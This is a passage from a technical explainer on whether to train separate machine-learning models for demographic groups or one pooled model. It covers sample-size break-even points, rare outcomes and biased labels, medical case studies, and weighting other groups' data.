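| Group | In-group records | Excess error, separate | Excess error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 40 equal groups | 500 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Break-even | 392 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| One of 200 equal groups | 100 | 0.200 | 0.051 |
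| A group with 0.15% of the records | 30 | 0.667 | 0.051 |

The hospital could therefore split its 20,000 records into at most 51 equal groups before separate models became worse on average. Separate models would still be better with 40 groups, but with 60, each group would have only 333 records and an excess error of 0.06. With 10,000 records, even 40 groups would be too many.

A separate model can raise error far more than it can lower it. Noise adds 1 to every figure in the table, so with 500 records the separate model lowers total squared error from 1.051 to 1.040, or about 1%. With 100 records it raises total error by 14%, and with 30 by 59%. The separate model can lower error by at most 0.051, which is the pooled model's error before noise is added, but the harm from thin data has no such limit.

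For the group of 30, the table understates the expected excess error. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that such approximations rest on large-sample theory and work best when there are many records per predictor. If the features follow normal distributions, the expected excess error is closer to $d\sigma^2/(n_k-d-1)$. This hardly changes the result for 500 records (0.042), but for 30 it gives $20/9\approx2.2$, more than three times the figure in the table. With fewer than 20 records, the training data do not determine a unique set of 20 weights. For less regular features, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) notes that the expected error may be infinite unless their distribution meets some condition. A developer can limit the error by penalizing large weights, which pulls predictions toward the group's average, or by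 giving data from other groups some weight in training.

The break-even point depends heavily on the pooling bias $b$. In general it is

$$n_k^{*}=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{b+d\,\sigma^2/n}.$$

The group would need about 1,800 records with a pooling bias of 0.01, and only about 100 with a bias of 0.2. If the bias is zero, $n_k^{*}$ equals $n$, so no group smaller than the whole population should have its own model.

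Small groups tend to have the largest pooling bias. If two groups have the same distribution of features, the pooled weights are roughly an average of the two groups' best weights, with each group counted in proportion to its number of records. With a 95–5 split, the pooled weights are 19 times as far from the smaller group's best weights as from the larger group's, and the squared bias is 361 times as large. The smaller group therefore has more to gain from its own model but less data to train it.

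A similar trade-off appears in federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train models together without handing over their data. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, measure how far the clients' best parameters lie from their average and call the square of this distance $R^2$. For clients with similar amounts of data, they prove that, on the least favorable problems, no method can bring a client's squared estimation error below the order of

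$$\min\!\left(\frac{d}{n_k},\,R^2\right)+\frac{d}{n}.$$

Below a threshold value of $R^2$, training one shared model achieves the best possible order of worst-case error, and above it, training a separate model for each client does. More elaborate methods cannot improve on the better of the two by more than a constant factor. That factor can matter a great deal in practice, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough. The theorem also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. The practical advice that follows from it is to train both kinds of model, test them and keep the better one. A small group can do this only if it has enough records to set some aside for testing.

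### How many records real groups have

Real groups differ greatly in size. In an earlier paper from the same series as Whittle's, and with the same title, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examine 20,413 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Of these, 14,774 are White, 1,584 are Black, 731 are Hispanic, 508 are Asian, 579 are from other groups and 2,237 are of unknown ethnicity. Dividing each group further by two sexes and four age bands would leave an average of 1,847 records per White subgroup but only about 64 per Asian subgroup.

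Riley and colleagues calculate that a logistic regression with nine predictors of acute kidney injury, which 17% of these patients developed, needs at least 511 patients. A separate model for each group would need roughly that many patients per group, so 40 equal groups would need 20,440 records, almost exactly the size of this dataset. The actual dataset has slightly too few Asian patients for their own model, even when they are treated as a single group.

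The minimum of 511 patients also leaves individual predictions very uncertain. Riley and colleagues compute a 95% uncertainty interval for each patient's risk, which reflects how much the estimate could vary with the training sample. The average interval is 2.7 percentage points wide when the model is trained on all 20,413 patients and 17 points wide when it is trained on 511. With 511, a patient whose true risk is 20% would typically have an interval from about 10% to 40%. A hospital that replaced a pooled model with separate models trained on about 500 patients each could expect a similar loss of precision.

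Giving a group just one parameter of its own can noticeably widen the intervals for that group. With 511 records and ethnicity left out of the model, Riley and colleagues found that the average interval was 17 points wide for both White and Asian patients. They then added an adjustment for each ethnic group, as in a coupled model, and raised the total to 795 records. The average width fell to 13 points for White patients but rose to 35 for Asian patients. A sample of that size would contain about 20 Asian patients, and a separate model would have to estimate all its weights from them.

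Narrow intervals do not prove that the pooled model is right for a group, because they measure estimation error but not the bias from pooling. A pooled model's prediction can also rest on few comparable patients. *Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the uncertainty of a patient's prediction as the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be equally precise. In models developed on more than 23,000 patients, that number was below 30 for some patients.

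### Rare outcomes shrink the useful sample

A group with many records can still provide little information about a yes-or-no outcome if one answer is much rarer than the other. HaiYing Wang's *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that if $n_1$ of the $n$ records have the rare outcome, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n_1$ instead of $1/n$. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to models that combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

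In logistic regression, a record from a person with event probability $p$ contributes information about the weights in proportion to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 2%, because the model would already have predicted that an unlikely event wouldn't happen. If everyone's risk is close to 2%, 500 records carry about as much information as 39 records with evenly balanced outcomes.

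One of the hospital's 40 equal groups would then have 500 records but only 10 events from which to estimate 20 weights, while the pooled model would have 400 events. A group's event rate therefore matters as much as its size. With a rate of 20%, the same 500 records would contain 100 events. Riley and colleagues calculate that a three-predictor model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes needs at least 453 patients, of whom only about 27 would develop an ulcer.

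Collecting more non-events helps little once they far outnumber the events. HaiYing Wang proves that a developer can discard most of them without losing precision in large samples, if the rest still greatly outnumber the events and the analysis corrects for the selection. Copying the events to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates less precise. A small group with 10 events needs more events, from new patients or from other groups' records.

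These results also assume a large number of events, even if their share is small, so they cannot be exact for a group with 10 events. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) points out that intersecting attributes quickly reduces the number of both events and non-events. In its simulations, tests based on large-sample theory were poorly calibrated for very small subgroups. The hospital would therefore have trouble both training the small group's model and finding out whether it works.

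### Biased labels and missing features

A small group's data may have faults that more records of the same kind would not fix. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_k = \text{noise}_k + \text{bias}_k + \text{variance}_k .$$

Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples are in the training data, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias here means a mismatch between the model and the best possible rule, which a more suitable hypothesis class or a separate model can reduce. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the recorded features, and only additional features can reduce it.

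Suppose the hospital's records include a useful blood test for most patients but rarely for those in one small group. Outcomes in that group will be harder to predict, however many of its members the hospital adds to the data. A separate model may still help by giving no weight to the usually missing test, but it cannot recover the missing information. It also needs more data to match the pooled model, because any variation the features don't explain counts as noise. If the noise variance in the group is 2 instead of 1, and the pooled model's error stays at 0.051, the break-even point doubles to about 784 records.

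Developers can tell whether a group's errors come from too little data or from missing features by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag fit curves of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, in which the first term falls as the sample size $n$ grows and $\delta$ is the error that remains. On a census dataset used to predict income, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates would remain. In a set of book reviews, by contrast, adding reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. Chen and colleagues also report that, in preliminary tests, separate classifiers raised the error rates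 of both groups, which they attribute to the smaller samples.

Group size alone is a poor guide to which groups a model predicts less accurately for. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the dataset and white patients made up 70.8%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though nearly the same share of each group died.

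Biased labels are harder to detect, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag leave them out of their analysis. Random mistakes in a group's labels act like extra noise, which a larger sample helps to average out, but systematic mistakes remain however large the sample. Suppose that 20% of patients in every group have a disease, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in one small group, so its records show only 15%. A separate model for that group will learn to predict 15%, and more data will only bring its estimate closer to that wrong figure. A pooled model trained mostly on correctly diagnosed patients would predict close to 20%.

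The hospital would probably conclude that the separate model was better, because it would test both models against the same faulty diagnoses. The benefit-of-splitting has the same weakness, since any difference in how features relate to recorded labels counts as a reason to split. To find the error, the hospital would need information from outside the records, such as a second diagnosis of a sample of patients by doctors who have not seen the first.

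## What comparisons with a pooled model have found

Models trained on only one group's data have usually been about as accurate for that group as a pooled model, and often less accurate when the group is small. Large gains are rare. Some of the results most favorable to group-specific models come from models that also learned from other groups' data, so they are weak evidence for training fully separate models.

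### Groups with thousands of examples

The simplest test uses groups that all have plenty of data, so that estimation error cannot hide the benefit of separate models. Wang and colleagues used 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, with 8,000 to 10,000 examples in each of two groups. On each dataset, they compared separate models with a group-blind model trained to do well on the worse-off group, first using logistic regression and then decision trees of depth seven.

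Splitting gained little when the two separate models mostly agreed. The gain was large, as the theory predicts, in two datasets where the models disagreed strongly although the groups had similar features. Where both the models and the features differed, every dataset benefited noticeably from splitting with logistic regression, but some benefited only slightly with decision trees, which are a richer hypothesis class.

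Wang and colleagues show the gains as colors on a chart and give no figures for individual groups. They also used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset as the "sensitive attribute", regardless of what it recorded. The experiment therefore supports their theory but does not show how often developers need separate models for groups defined by sex or race.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a pooled neural network with models trained on each demographic group alone, which they call stratified training. They divided the patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. Their largest dataset covers 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, and they used it to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted death in two intensive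 care datasets, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

The two main measures were AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risks and how often the outcome occurred.

Separate models rarely improved on the pooled model by either measure. In both intensive care datasets the pooled model did best for every group, and for readmission no alternative beat it. The clearest improvements were for younger patients in the Stanford mortality task. For patients aged 18 to 29, the pooled model's predictions were off by 0.63 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the group's death rate of 0.69%. A separate model reduced that error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to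 0.52). For patients aged 30 to 44, the reduction was 0.27 points. The separate models for these two age groups were no better than the pooled model at ranking patients by risk.

Even this dataset has few deaths in some groups. Its smallest ethnic group, 8,189 Black patients, had a death rate of 2%, or about 163 deaths, and only about 100 of those would have been in the training data. The 111,452 White patients had more than 2,200 deaths. The estimates for small groups are also imprecise. For example, the pooled model's AUC for Black patients could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.87. Some of the results therefore show only that Pfohl and colleagues could not detect an advantage for separate models.

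The pooled model in the Stanford tasks was also a strong baseline because it received age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs and was flexible enough to learn different rules for different groups. Pfohl and colleagues caution that simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance might give different results.

### Groups with hundreds of examples or fewer

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) argues that under-represented patients need specialized models. One task was to predict deaths among intensive care patients. The training data contained 14,681 records, of which about 1,400 (9.6%) came from Black patients. A pooled neural network predicted 61% of all deaths but only 50% of deaths among Black patients.

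Afrose and colleagues report that models trained on one group's records alone did worse than the pooled model on almost all measures. They give no figures, but attribute the result to the small samples. The specialized models they recommend are trained on everyone's records, with extra copies of the target group's records that have the rarer outcomes.

They also tried a much smaller change, keeping the pooled model and choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. This made little difference in larger groups and lowered performance in smaller ones, such as patients under 30, who made up 4% of the data. A few dozen outcomes may be too few to choose even a single threshold reliably.

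Problems with thin data can stay hidden until a model meets patients from somewhere else. *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* (2025) compares separate models for men and women with a pooled one for predicting post-traumatic stress disorder a year after a trauma. In tests on data from the same source as the training data, every model had an AUC of at least 0.95. On outside data, the results were very different:

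| Method | Pooled, both sexes | Men's model | Women's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The women's XGBoost model detected 3% of the cases, while the pooled version detected 68%. The pooled figures cover men and women together, so they do not show exactly how much each sex lost. But even without that comparison, a screening test that misses 97% of cases is useless, and this failure did not show up in the internal results.

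The most favorable recent result comes from Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*. An aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst, and the task was to predict which ones would burst or need repair. The data cover 159 women, 36 of whom had one of these outcomes, and 378 men, 65 of whom did. Kerr and colleagues trained boosted classifiers, which add up many simple models, and repeated the test on five random splits of the data. The averages over the five splits are:

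| | Women, pooled | Women, separate | Men, pooled | Men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 81.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The separate models ranked patients of both sexes better than the pooled model did, but they made more wrong yes-or-no predictions for women. Each test set contained only about 31 women, of whom about seven had the outcome, so ranking one or two patients differently could noticeably change the AUC. For women, the separate models' AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across the five splits. The paper's abstract compares each model's best split, which makes the advantage look larger than the averages do.

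Kerr and colleagues also trained a single model on equal numbers of women and men, matched by aneurysm size. This model improved predictions for women without making them worse for men, so part of the benefit women got from a separate model may have come from no longer being outnumbered in the training data.

Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, report that separate models helped men but not women. They trained eight kinds of classifier on 127 men and 185 women to detect a common form of fatty liver disease. The best pooled model had an AUC of 0.769, compared with 0.793 for the men's model and 0.681 for the women's. But the pooled figure again covers both sexes together, and the pooled model may have been better for one than the other, so the comparison does not establish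 that either sex gained or lost from splitting. With only 55 men in the test set, the confidence interval for the men's AUC runs from 0.68 to 0.90.

The women's model did worse although it had more training data, so sample size alone cannot explain the gap. Jamalinia and colleagues suggest that routine clinical measurements are less informative about the disease in women, and they recommend adding risk factors specific to women. If they are right, the data lack useful features, and training separate models cannot add them.

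### Medical images

One of the best-known results in favor of group-specific models comes from heart scans. In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) used scans of 5,903 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. About 80% were White, and the smallest of the six racial groups had 87 people. The researchers used nnU-Net, a neural network for marking structures in medical images, to outline the heart's chambers and muscle. The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0% to 100%.

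The table compares an ordinary pooled model, a separate model for each group, and a pooled model trained on batches with equal numbers of images from every group. The scores for White people in the last two columns are derived from the averages Puyol-Antón and colleagues report.

| Group | Ordinary pooled model | Group models | Pooled model with balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.5 | about 91.1 | about 90.9 |
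| Mixed | 84.52 | 93.17 | 93.84 |
| Asian | 88.90 | 93.34 | 93.65 |
| Black | 85.88 | 92.15 | 93.07 |
| Chinese | 87.63 | 93.04 | 94.35 |
| Other | 85.66 | 93.08 | 93.50 |

(The paper also gives 83.82 as the ordinary pooled model's score for Chinese people.)

The group models did much better than the ordinary pooled model for every minority group. However, each network made 500 passes through everybody's scans before making another 500 through its own group's, so it was not trained on in-group data alone. The pooled model with balanced batches did slightly better than the group models for all five minority groups. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from giving minority scans more weight in training, and separation itself may have contributed nothing.

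Puyol-Antón and colleagues rank the group models first because their scores varied less between groups than those from balanced batches, with a standard deviation of 0.89 against 1.22. Small differences are a poor guide to quality here, because another model, developed on just 87 people from each group, had an even lower standard deviation of 0.65 but scored only about 80% for everyone. The group models also lowered the score for White people by about 2.4 points, which thin data cannot explain because that group had thousands of scans.

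Later work on this problem has focused mainly on pooled models. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) trained models on scans from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people, far too few to train a separate network. Showing the model the Black people's scans more often significantly improved its results for Black people without significantly reducing them for White people. An earlier investigation had found that differences outside the heart contributed to the racial gap, so Lee and colleagues also cropped the scans to the heart. This improved the results for both groups and narrowed the gap. Tests on 84 patients at a London hospital found no statistically significant gap. The two groups seemed to need different models partly because of image content irrelevant to the task, and removing that content worked better than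 splitting the data.

In skin disease diagnosis, Xu and colleagues compared pooled networks with a baseline called GroupModel, which they describe as a separate model for each group, trained only on that group's data. They used two datasets and two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

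| Dataset and group | ResNet-18, pooled | ResNet-18, separate | VGG-11, pooled | VGG-11, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, younger | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
| ISIC 2019, older | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.422 | 0.430 |

The separate models scored higher in six of the eight comparisons and lower in two. No difference exceeds 0.008, and each figure is an average of only three runs, so some differences could be chance. Similarly, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found in *MEDFAIR* that none of ten alternatives significantly outperformed ordinary pooled training across ten medical imaging datasets, although none of these alternatives used fully separate networks.

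Xu and colleagues also trained networks on different combinations of skin types from Fitzpatrick-17k, which has 16,577 images of 114 conditions. For patients with dark skin, a network trained only on dark skin was less accurate than one trained only on light skin, probably because the light-skin set is much larger. For patients with light skin, the best training set contained all the light-skin images and the lightest of the three dark skin types. It gave 2.1% higher accuracy than the full dataset.

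The dark-skin result is hard to reconcile with the table, where, with ResNet-18, the separate model for dark skin does at least as well as a pooled model trained on all the images. If both results hold, adding dark-skin images to the light-skin set would have to make the network no better, or even worse, at diagnosing dark skin. The difference between accuracy and F1 might explain the conflict. GroupModel also may not have been trained only on in-group data, since Xu and colleagues attribute the method to Puyol-Antón and colleagues, whose group models were first trained on everyone's scans.

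### Why the results differ

In most of these comparisons, splitting changes both whose data the model learns from and how much data it has. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of data fixed. They started with a model trained on a random sample of everyone, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on further examples. For each attribute, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions and recognizing toxic comments.

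They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning data. The slope estimates how much accuracy the group gains as that share goes from 0 to 100%. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. For age in the chest X-rays the slope was about zero, and the model was as accurate for older patients when fine-tuned on none of their images as when fine-tuned only on theirs. The collection that a skin image came from mattered much more. Leaving out one collection lowered accuracy on its images by almost 10%. Alloula and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which accuracy on medical images of women stayed level or fell as women's share of the training data increased.

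A slope of zero is a strong argument against a separate model. A separate model would use only one group's examples, and in this experiment fine-tuning on those examples worked no better than fine-tuning on the same number of examples from other people. In practice, the separate model would also have fewer examples than the pooled one.

Alloula and colleagues found that three common explanations did not reliably predict the slope: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the starting model served it, and how unbalanced its labels were. A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each case before making a prediction. They also proved a limited version of this result. When only the last layer is fine-tuned and people with the same label have similar representations in both groups,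 changing the mix of groups can have only a small effect on each group's accuracy.

This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that splitting helps most when groups have similar features, because Alloula and colleagues compare people with the same label. In Dwork and colleagues' example with opposite labels, the groups look alike overall, but people with the same label lie on opposite sides of zero, so both approaches favor separate models. A developer can measure the distance between representations before training separate models, though a small group may have too few cases for a precise estimate.

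Splitting helped most reliably with logistic regression in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and rarely helped with the neural networks in Pfohl and colleagues'. The flexibility of the pooled model would explain this difference, since a flexible network leaves little pooling bias to remove. But such a network would also have the most trouble learning from a few hundred patients.

The result of a comparison also depends on the measure used. Adding a constant to every score in a group can correct risks that are too low or too high, but it doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC within the group stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (2025) reports that a pooled model was poorly calibrated for Black patients. Among those whose five-year risk it put at about 28%, almost 36% had the outcome. A model specific to Black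 patients came closer, with about 33% having the outcome at a predicted risk of about 30%. A developer who finds such an error could first try adjusting the pooled model's scores for the group, which requires far less data than training a new model. But it still requires some data. In Afrose and colleagues' mortality task, the model predicted fewer of the deaths in several small groups when its scores were calibrated separately for each group.

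### The heart-risk equations

Separate models have been in routine medical use for more than a decade. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors in the United States used them to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, with a risk of 7.5% as an important threshold. The equations are four separate models, for white women, white men, Black women and Black men, with inputs such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. They are called "pooled" because they combine data from several long-running studies.

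Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues developed the equations using data on 11,240 white women and 9,098 white men but only 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men. For people of other backgrounds, the guideline suggested using the equations for white people.

Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, checked the equations against data on 26,689 adults from six US studies. The equations overestimated risk by about 20% on average, and the errors were especially serious for Black adults. For about 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible, the estimated risk was either less than 70% or more than 250% of the estimate for a white person with otherwise identical risk factors. Differences that large are implausible as a general effect of race, but are to be expected when two sets of weights come from separate samples, one of them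 small.

To revise the equations, Yadlowsky and colleagues dropped the oldest study, whose participants had joined in the 1940s, and added more recent ones with more Black participants. They also replaced the four equations with two, one for each sex. Race became an input that could change the weights of the other features, and a penalty on large weights kept the differences between Black and white adults small unless the data clearly supported them. The new equations were more accurate for all four groups and would move about 11.8 million adults out of the high-risk category.

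These statistical reasons for change did not require removing race. The American Heart Association went further with its PREVENT equations, which Khan, Matsushita and colleagues presented in 2023. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but does not use race. Its developers regard race as a social category and a poor stand-in for the causes of disease. Including race in an equation can suggest that health differences between racial groups are biological and fixed, and can lead doctors to treat two patients with the same measurements differently. PREVENT instead offers an optional measure of deprivation in the area where a patient lives.

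Someone could accept or reject this ethical argument whether or not equations with race were somewhat more accurate. PREVENT's performance does not show how leaving out race affects accuracy, because its developers also used much more recent data, added kidney function as an input and included heart failure among the outcomes. Measuring that effect would require fitting equations with and without race to the same data and comparing their accuracy for each group.

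Khan and colleagues had enough data to fit separate PREVENT equations for women and men. They developed the equations on about 3.3 million people, including well over a million of each sex, and tested them on another 3.3 million.

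## Training each group's model on other groups' data too

Few groups have as much data as PREVENT's developers had for each sex, but a group with only a few hundred records can still have its own model if that model also learns from other groups' data. The simplest method trains each group's model on everyone's records but gives less weight to mistakes on records from outside the group.

### One weight for all out-of-group examples

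Let $n_{-k} = n - n_k$ be the number of out-of-group examples for group $k$, and let $\hat\ell_k(c)$ and $\hat\ell_{-k}(c)$ be the error rates of a classifier $c$ on the in-group and out-of-group training data. Dwork and colleagues set a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and select the classifier that minimizes

$$n_k\,\hat\ell_k(c) + \theta\, n_{-k}\,\hat\ell_{-k}(c).$$

The first term is the number of in-group mistakes, and the second is the number of out-of-group mistakes multiplied by $\theta$. When $\theta = 0$, the second term disappears and the group gets an ordinary separate model. When $\theta = 1$, all mistakes count equally, so every group gets the same pooled model. Values in between give each group its own model, still trained on everyone's data.

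Even a small weight $\theta$ can let the out-of-group data dominate. For a group of 500 in a dataset of 20,000, a weight of 0.1 makes the other 19,500 records count as 1,950, nearly four times the group's own total. The in-group data carry at least half the total weight only if $\theta$ is below about 0.026. If a training procedure does not support weights, the developer can instead train on all the in-group examples and a random fraction $\theta$ of the out-of-group examples.

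### How the error depends on the weight

Whether out-of-group data help depends on whether the groups agree about which classifiers are better. Dwork and colleagues measure disagreement with a number $\Delta$ such that, for any two groups $j$ and $k$ and any two classifiers $c$ and $c'$,

$$\big|\,(\ell_j(c)-\ell_j(c')) - (\ell_k(c)-\ell_k(c'))\,\big| \le \Delta .$$

One group can be much harder to classify than another without raising $\Delta$. If every classifier's error rate is 10 percentage points higher in group $k$ than in group $j$, the difference in error rate between any two classifiers is the same in both groups, so $\Delta$ is zero. In the example with opposite labels, switching from one rule to its reverse lowers one group's error rate by 100 points and raises the other's by 100, so $\Delta$ is 2, its largest possible value.

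The error bound follows in four steps. Suppose the hypothesis class contains $|\mathcal{C}|$ classifiers and the developer accepts a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails.

1. An in-group mistake adds 1 to the weighted total and an out-of-group mistake adds $\theta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random amounts can stray from its expected value. It implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the totals of all the classifiers are within $t = \sqrt{\tfrac12 (n_k + \theta^2 n_{-k}) \log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}$ of their expected values.
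2. Let $\hat c$ be the classifier that training selects and $c^*$ the best one for group $k$. Since $\hat c$ has the lowest total on the training data, its expected total is at most $2t$ above that of $c^*$.
3. Let $e$ be the amount by which $\hat c$ is worse than $c^*$ in group $k$, which is its excess error. By the definition of $\Delta$, $\hat c$ is worse than $c^*$ by at least $e - \Delta$ outside the group. Therefore $n_k e + \theta n_{-k}(e-\Delta) \le 2t$.
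4. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\,(n_k+\theta^2 n_{-k})\,\log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)} \;+\; \theta\, n_{-k}\,\Delta}{n_k+\theta\, n_{-k}} .$$

The square root reflects estimation error, and the term with $\Delta$ reflects the error added by learning from people for whom other classifiers may be better. With $\theta = 0$ the bound is $\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)/n_k}$, which depends only on the in-group data. With $\theta = 1$ it is $\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)/n} + (n_{-k}/n)\Delta$, so the estimation error is much smaller but the bound includes nearly all of $\Delta$.

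The bound is lowest at $\theta = 0$ when

$$n_k \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta},$$

which is the point where the bound for in-group data alone has already fallen to $\Delta$. With a million candidate classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 3,500 in-group examples if $\Delta = 0.1$, and about 14,000 if $\Delta = 0.05$. The number of out-of-group examples does not appear in the condition. Once a group is this large, the bound gives no reason to use other groups' data, however plentiful they are.

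For a group of 500 in a dataset of 20,000, with the same million candidates, the bound takes these values:

| $\Delta$ | Best $\theta$ | In-group data only ($\theta=0$) | Best $\theta$ | Pooled ($\theta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.265 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.265 | 0.136 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.223 | 0.237 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.334 |

(These values come from minimizing the bound numerically. Dwork and colleagues also print a formula for the best $\theta$, but it must contain an error, since it gives 6.2 for the second row.)

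In this table, the best $\theta$ improves on the better of the two extremes by at most 0.014. Choosing between mostly pooling and mostly separating matters far more than the exact weight, at least for the guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues extend the result to the joint loss of all the groups' models, but the extended bound quickly becomes uninformative as the number of groups grows. One of its terms is $5RK\tau$, where $R$ measures how sensitive the joint loss is to changes in the groups' results (it is 1 for overall error) and $\tau = \sqrt{(2/n)\log(8|\mathcal{C}|(n+K)/\delta)}$. With 20,000 records ($n$) and a million classifiers ($|\mathcal{C}|$), this term is about 0.54 for two groups ($K = 2$) and 10.7 for 40. Reducing it to 0.1 for 40 groups would take about 300 million records.

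### What borrowing could gain in the hospital example

A worst-case bound can understate the benefit of a small $\theta$, and the earlier break-even calculation for linear regression is more realistic. The hospital in that example had 20,000 records, 20 features, a noise variance of 1 and a pooling bias of 0.05. If we again assume that features have the same distribution in every group, and treat everyone outside the group as following a single rule, training with weight $\theta$ produces roughly a weighted average of two sets of regression coefficients, one estimated from in-group data and the other from out-of-group data.

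Let $V_{\text{in}} = d\sigma^2/n_k$ be the excess error of the in-group estimate, and let $V_{\text{out}}$ be the excess error of the out-of-group estimate when the hospital applies it to group $k$. Nearly all of $V_{\text{out}}$ is bias, and it is slightly above 0.05 here. The best average of the two has an excess error of

$$\frac{V_{\text{in}}\,V_{\text{out}}}{V_{\text{in}}+V_{\text{out}}},$$

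which is lower than either.

| In-group records | Separate | Pooled | Best $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| 392 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.667 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

Borrowing other groups' data helps most near the break-even point, where it halves the excess error. A group with 30 records does little better than it would with the pooled model, because it has too little data to correct much of that model's bias, but it avoids the much larger error of a separate model.

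The best $\theta$ is about 0.02 in every row. It depends on how different the groups are and on the number of out-of-group records, but hardly on the group's size. $\theta$ does not have to be exact. For the group of 500, a $\theta$ five times too small gives an excess error of 0.031 and one five times too large gives 0.035, both better than a separate or pooled model.

Under squared error, giving out-of-group data a little weight always helps in principle. The error from bias grows with the square of that weight, so a tiny weight adds almost no bias error while it reduces estimation error. But with 5,000 in-group records, the gain would be less than 0.001. Dwork and colleagues' cutoff comes from the way their bound adds bias to estimation error, so it doesn't imply that large groups must stop using other groups' data.

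### Choosing the weight by testing

A developer does not know $\Delta$. Computing it requires knowing how every pair of classifiers compares in the small group, which cannot be determined from that group's data. $\Delta$ is also pessimistic, because it covers classifiers that no training procedure would select. Dwork and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\theta$ by cross-validation. Their candidates were 0 and the powers of two from $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) to 1, which allows for the very small weights needed in the hospital example.

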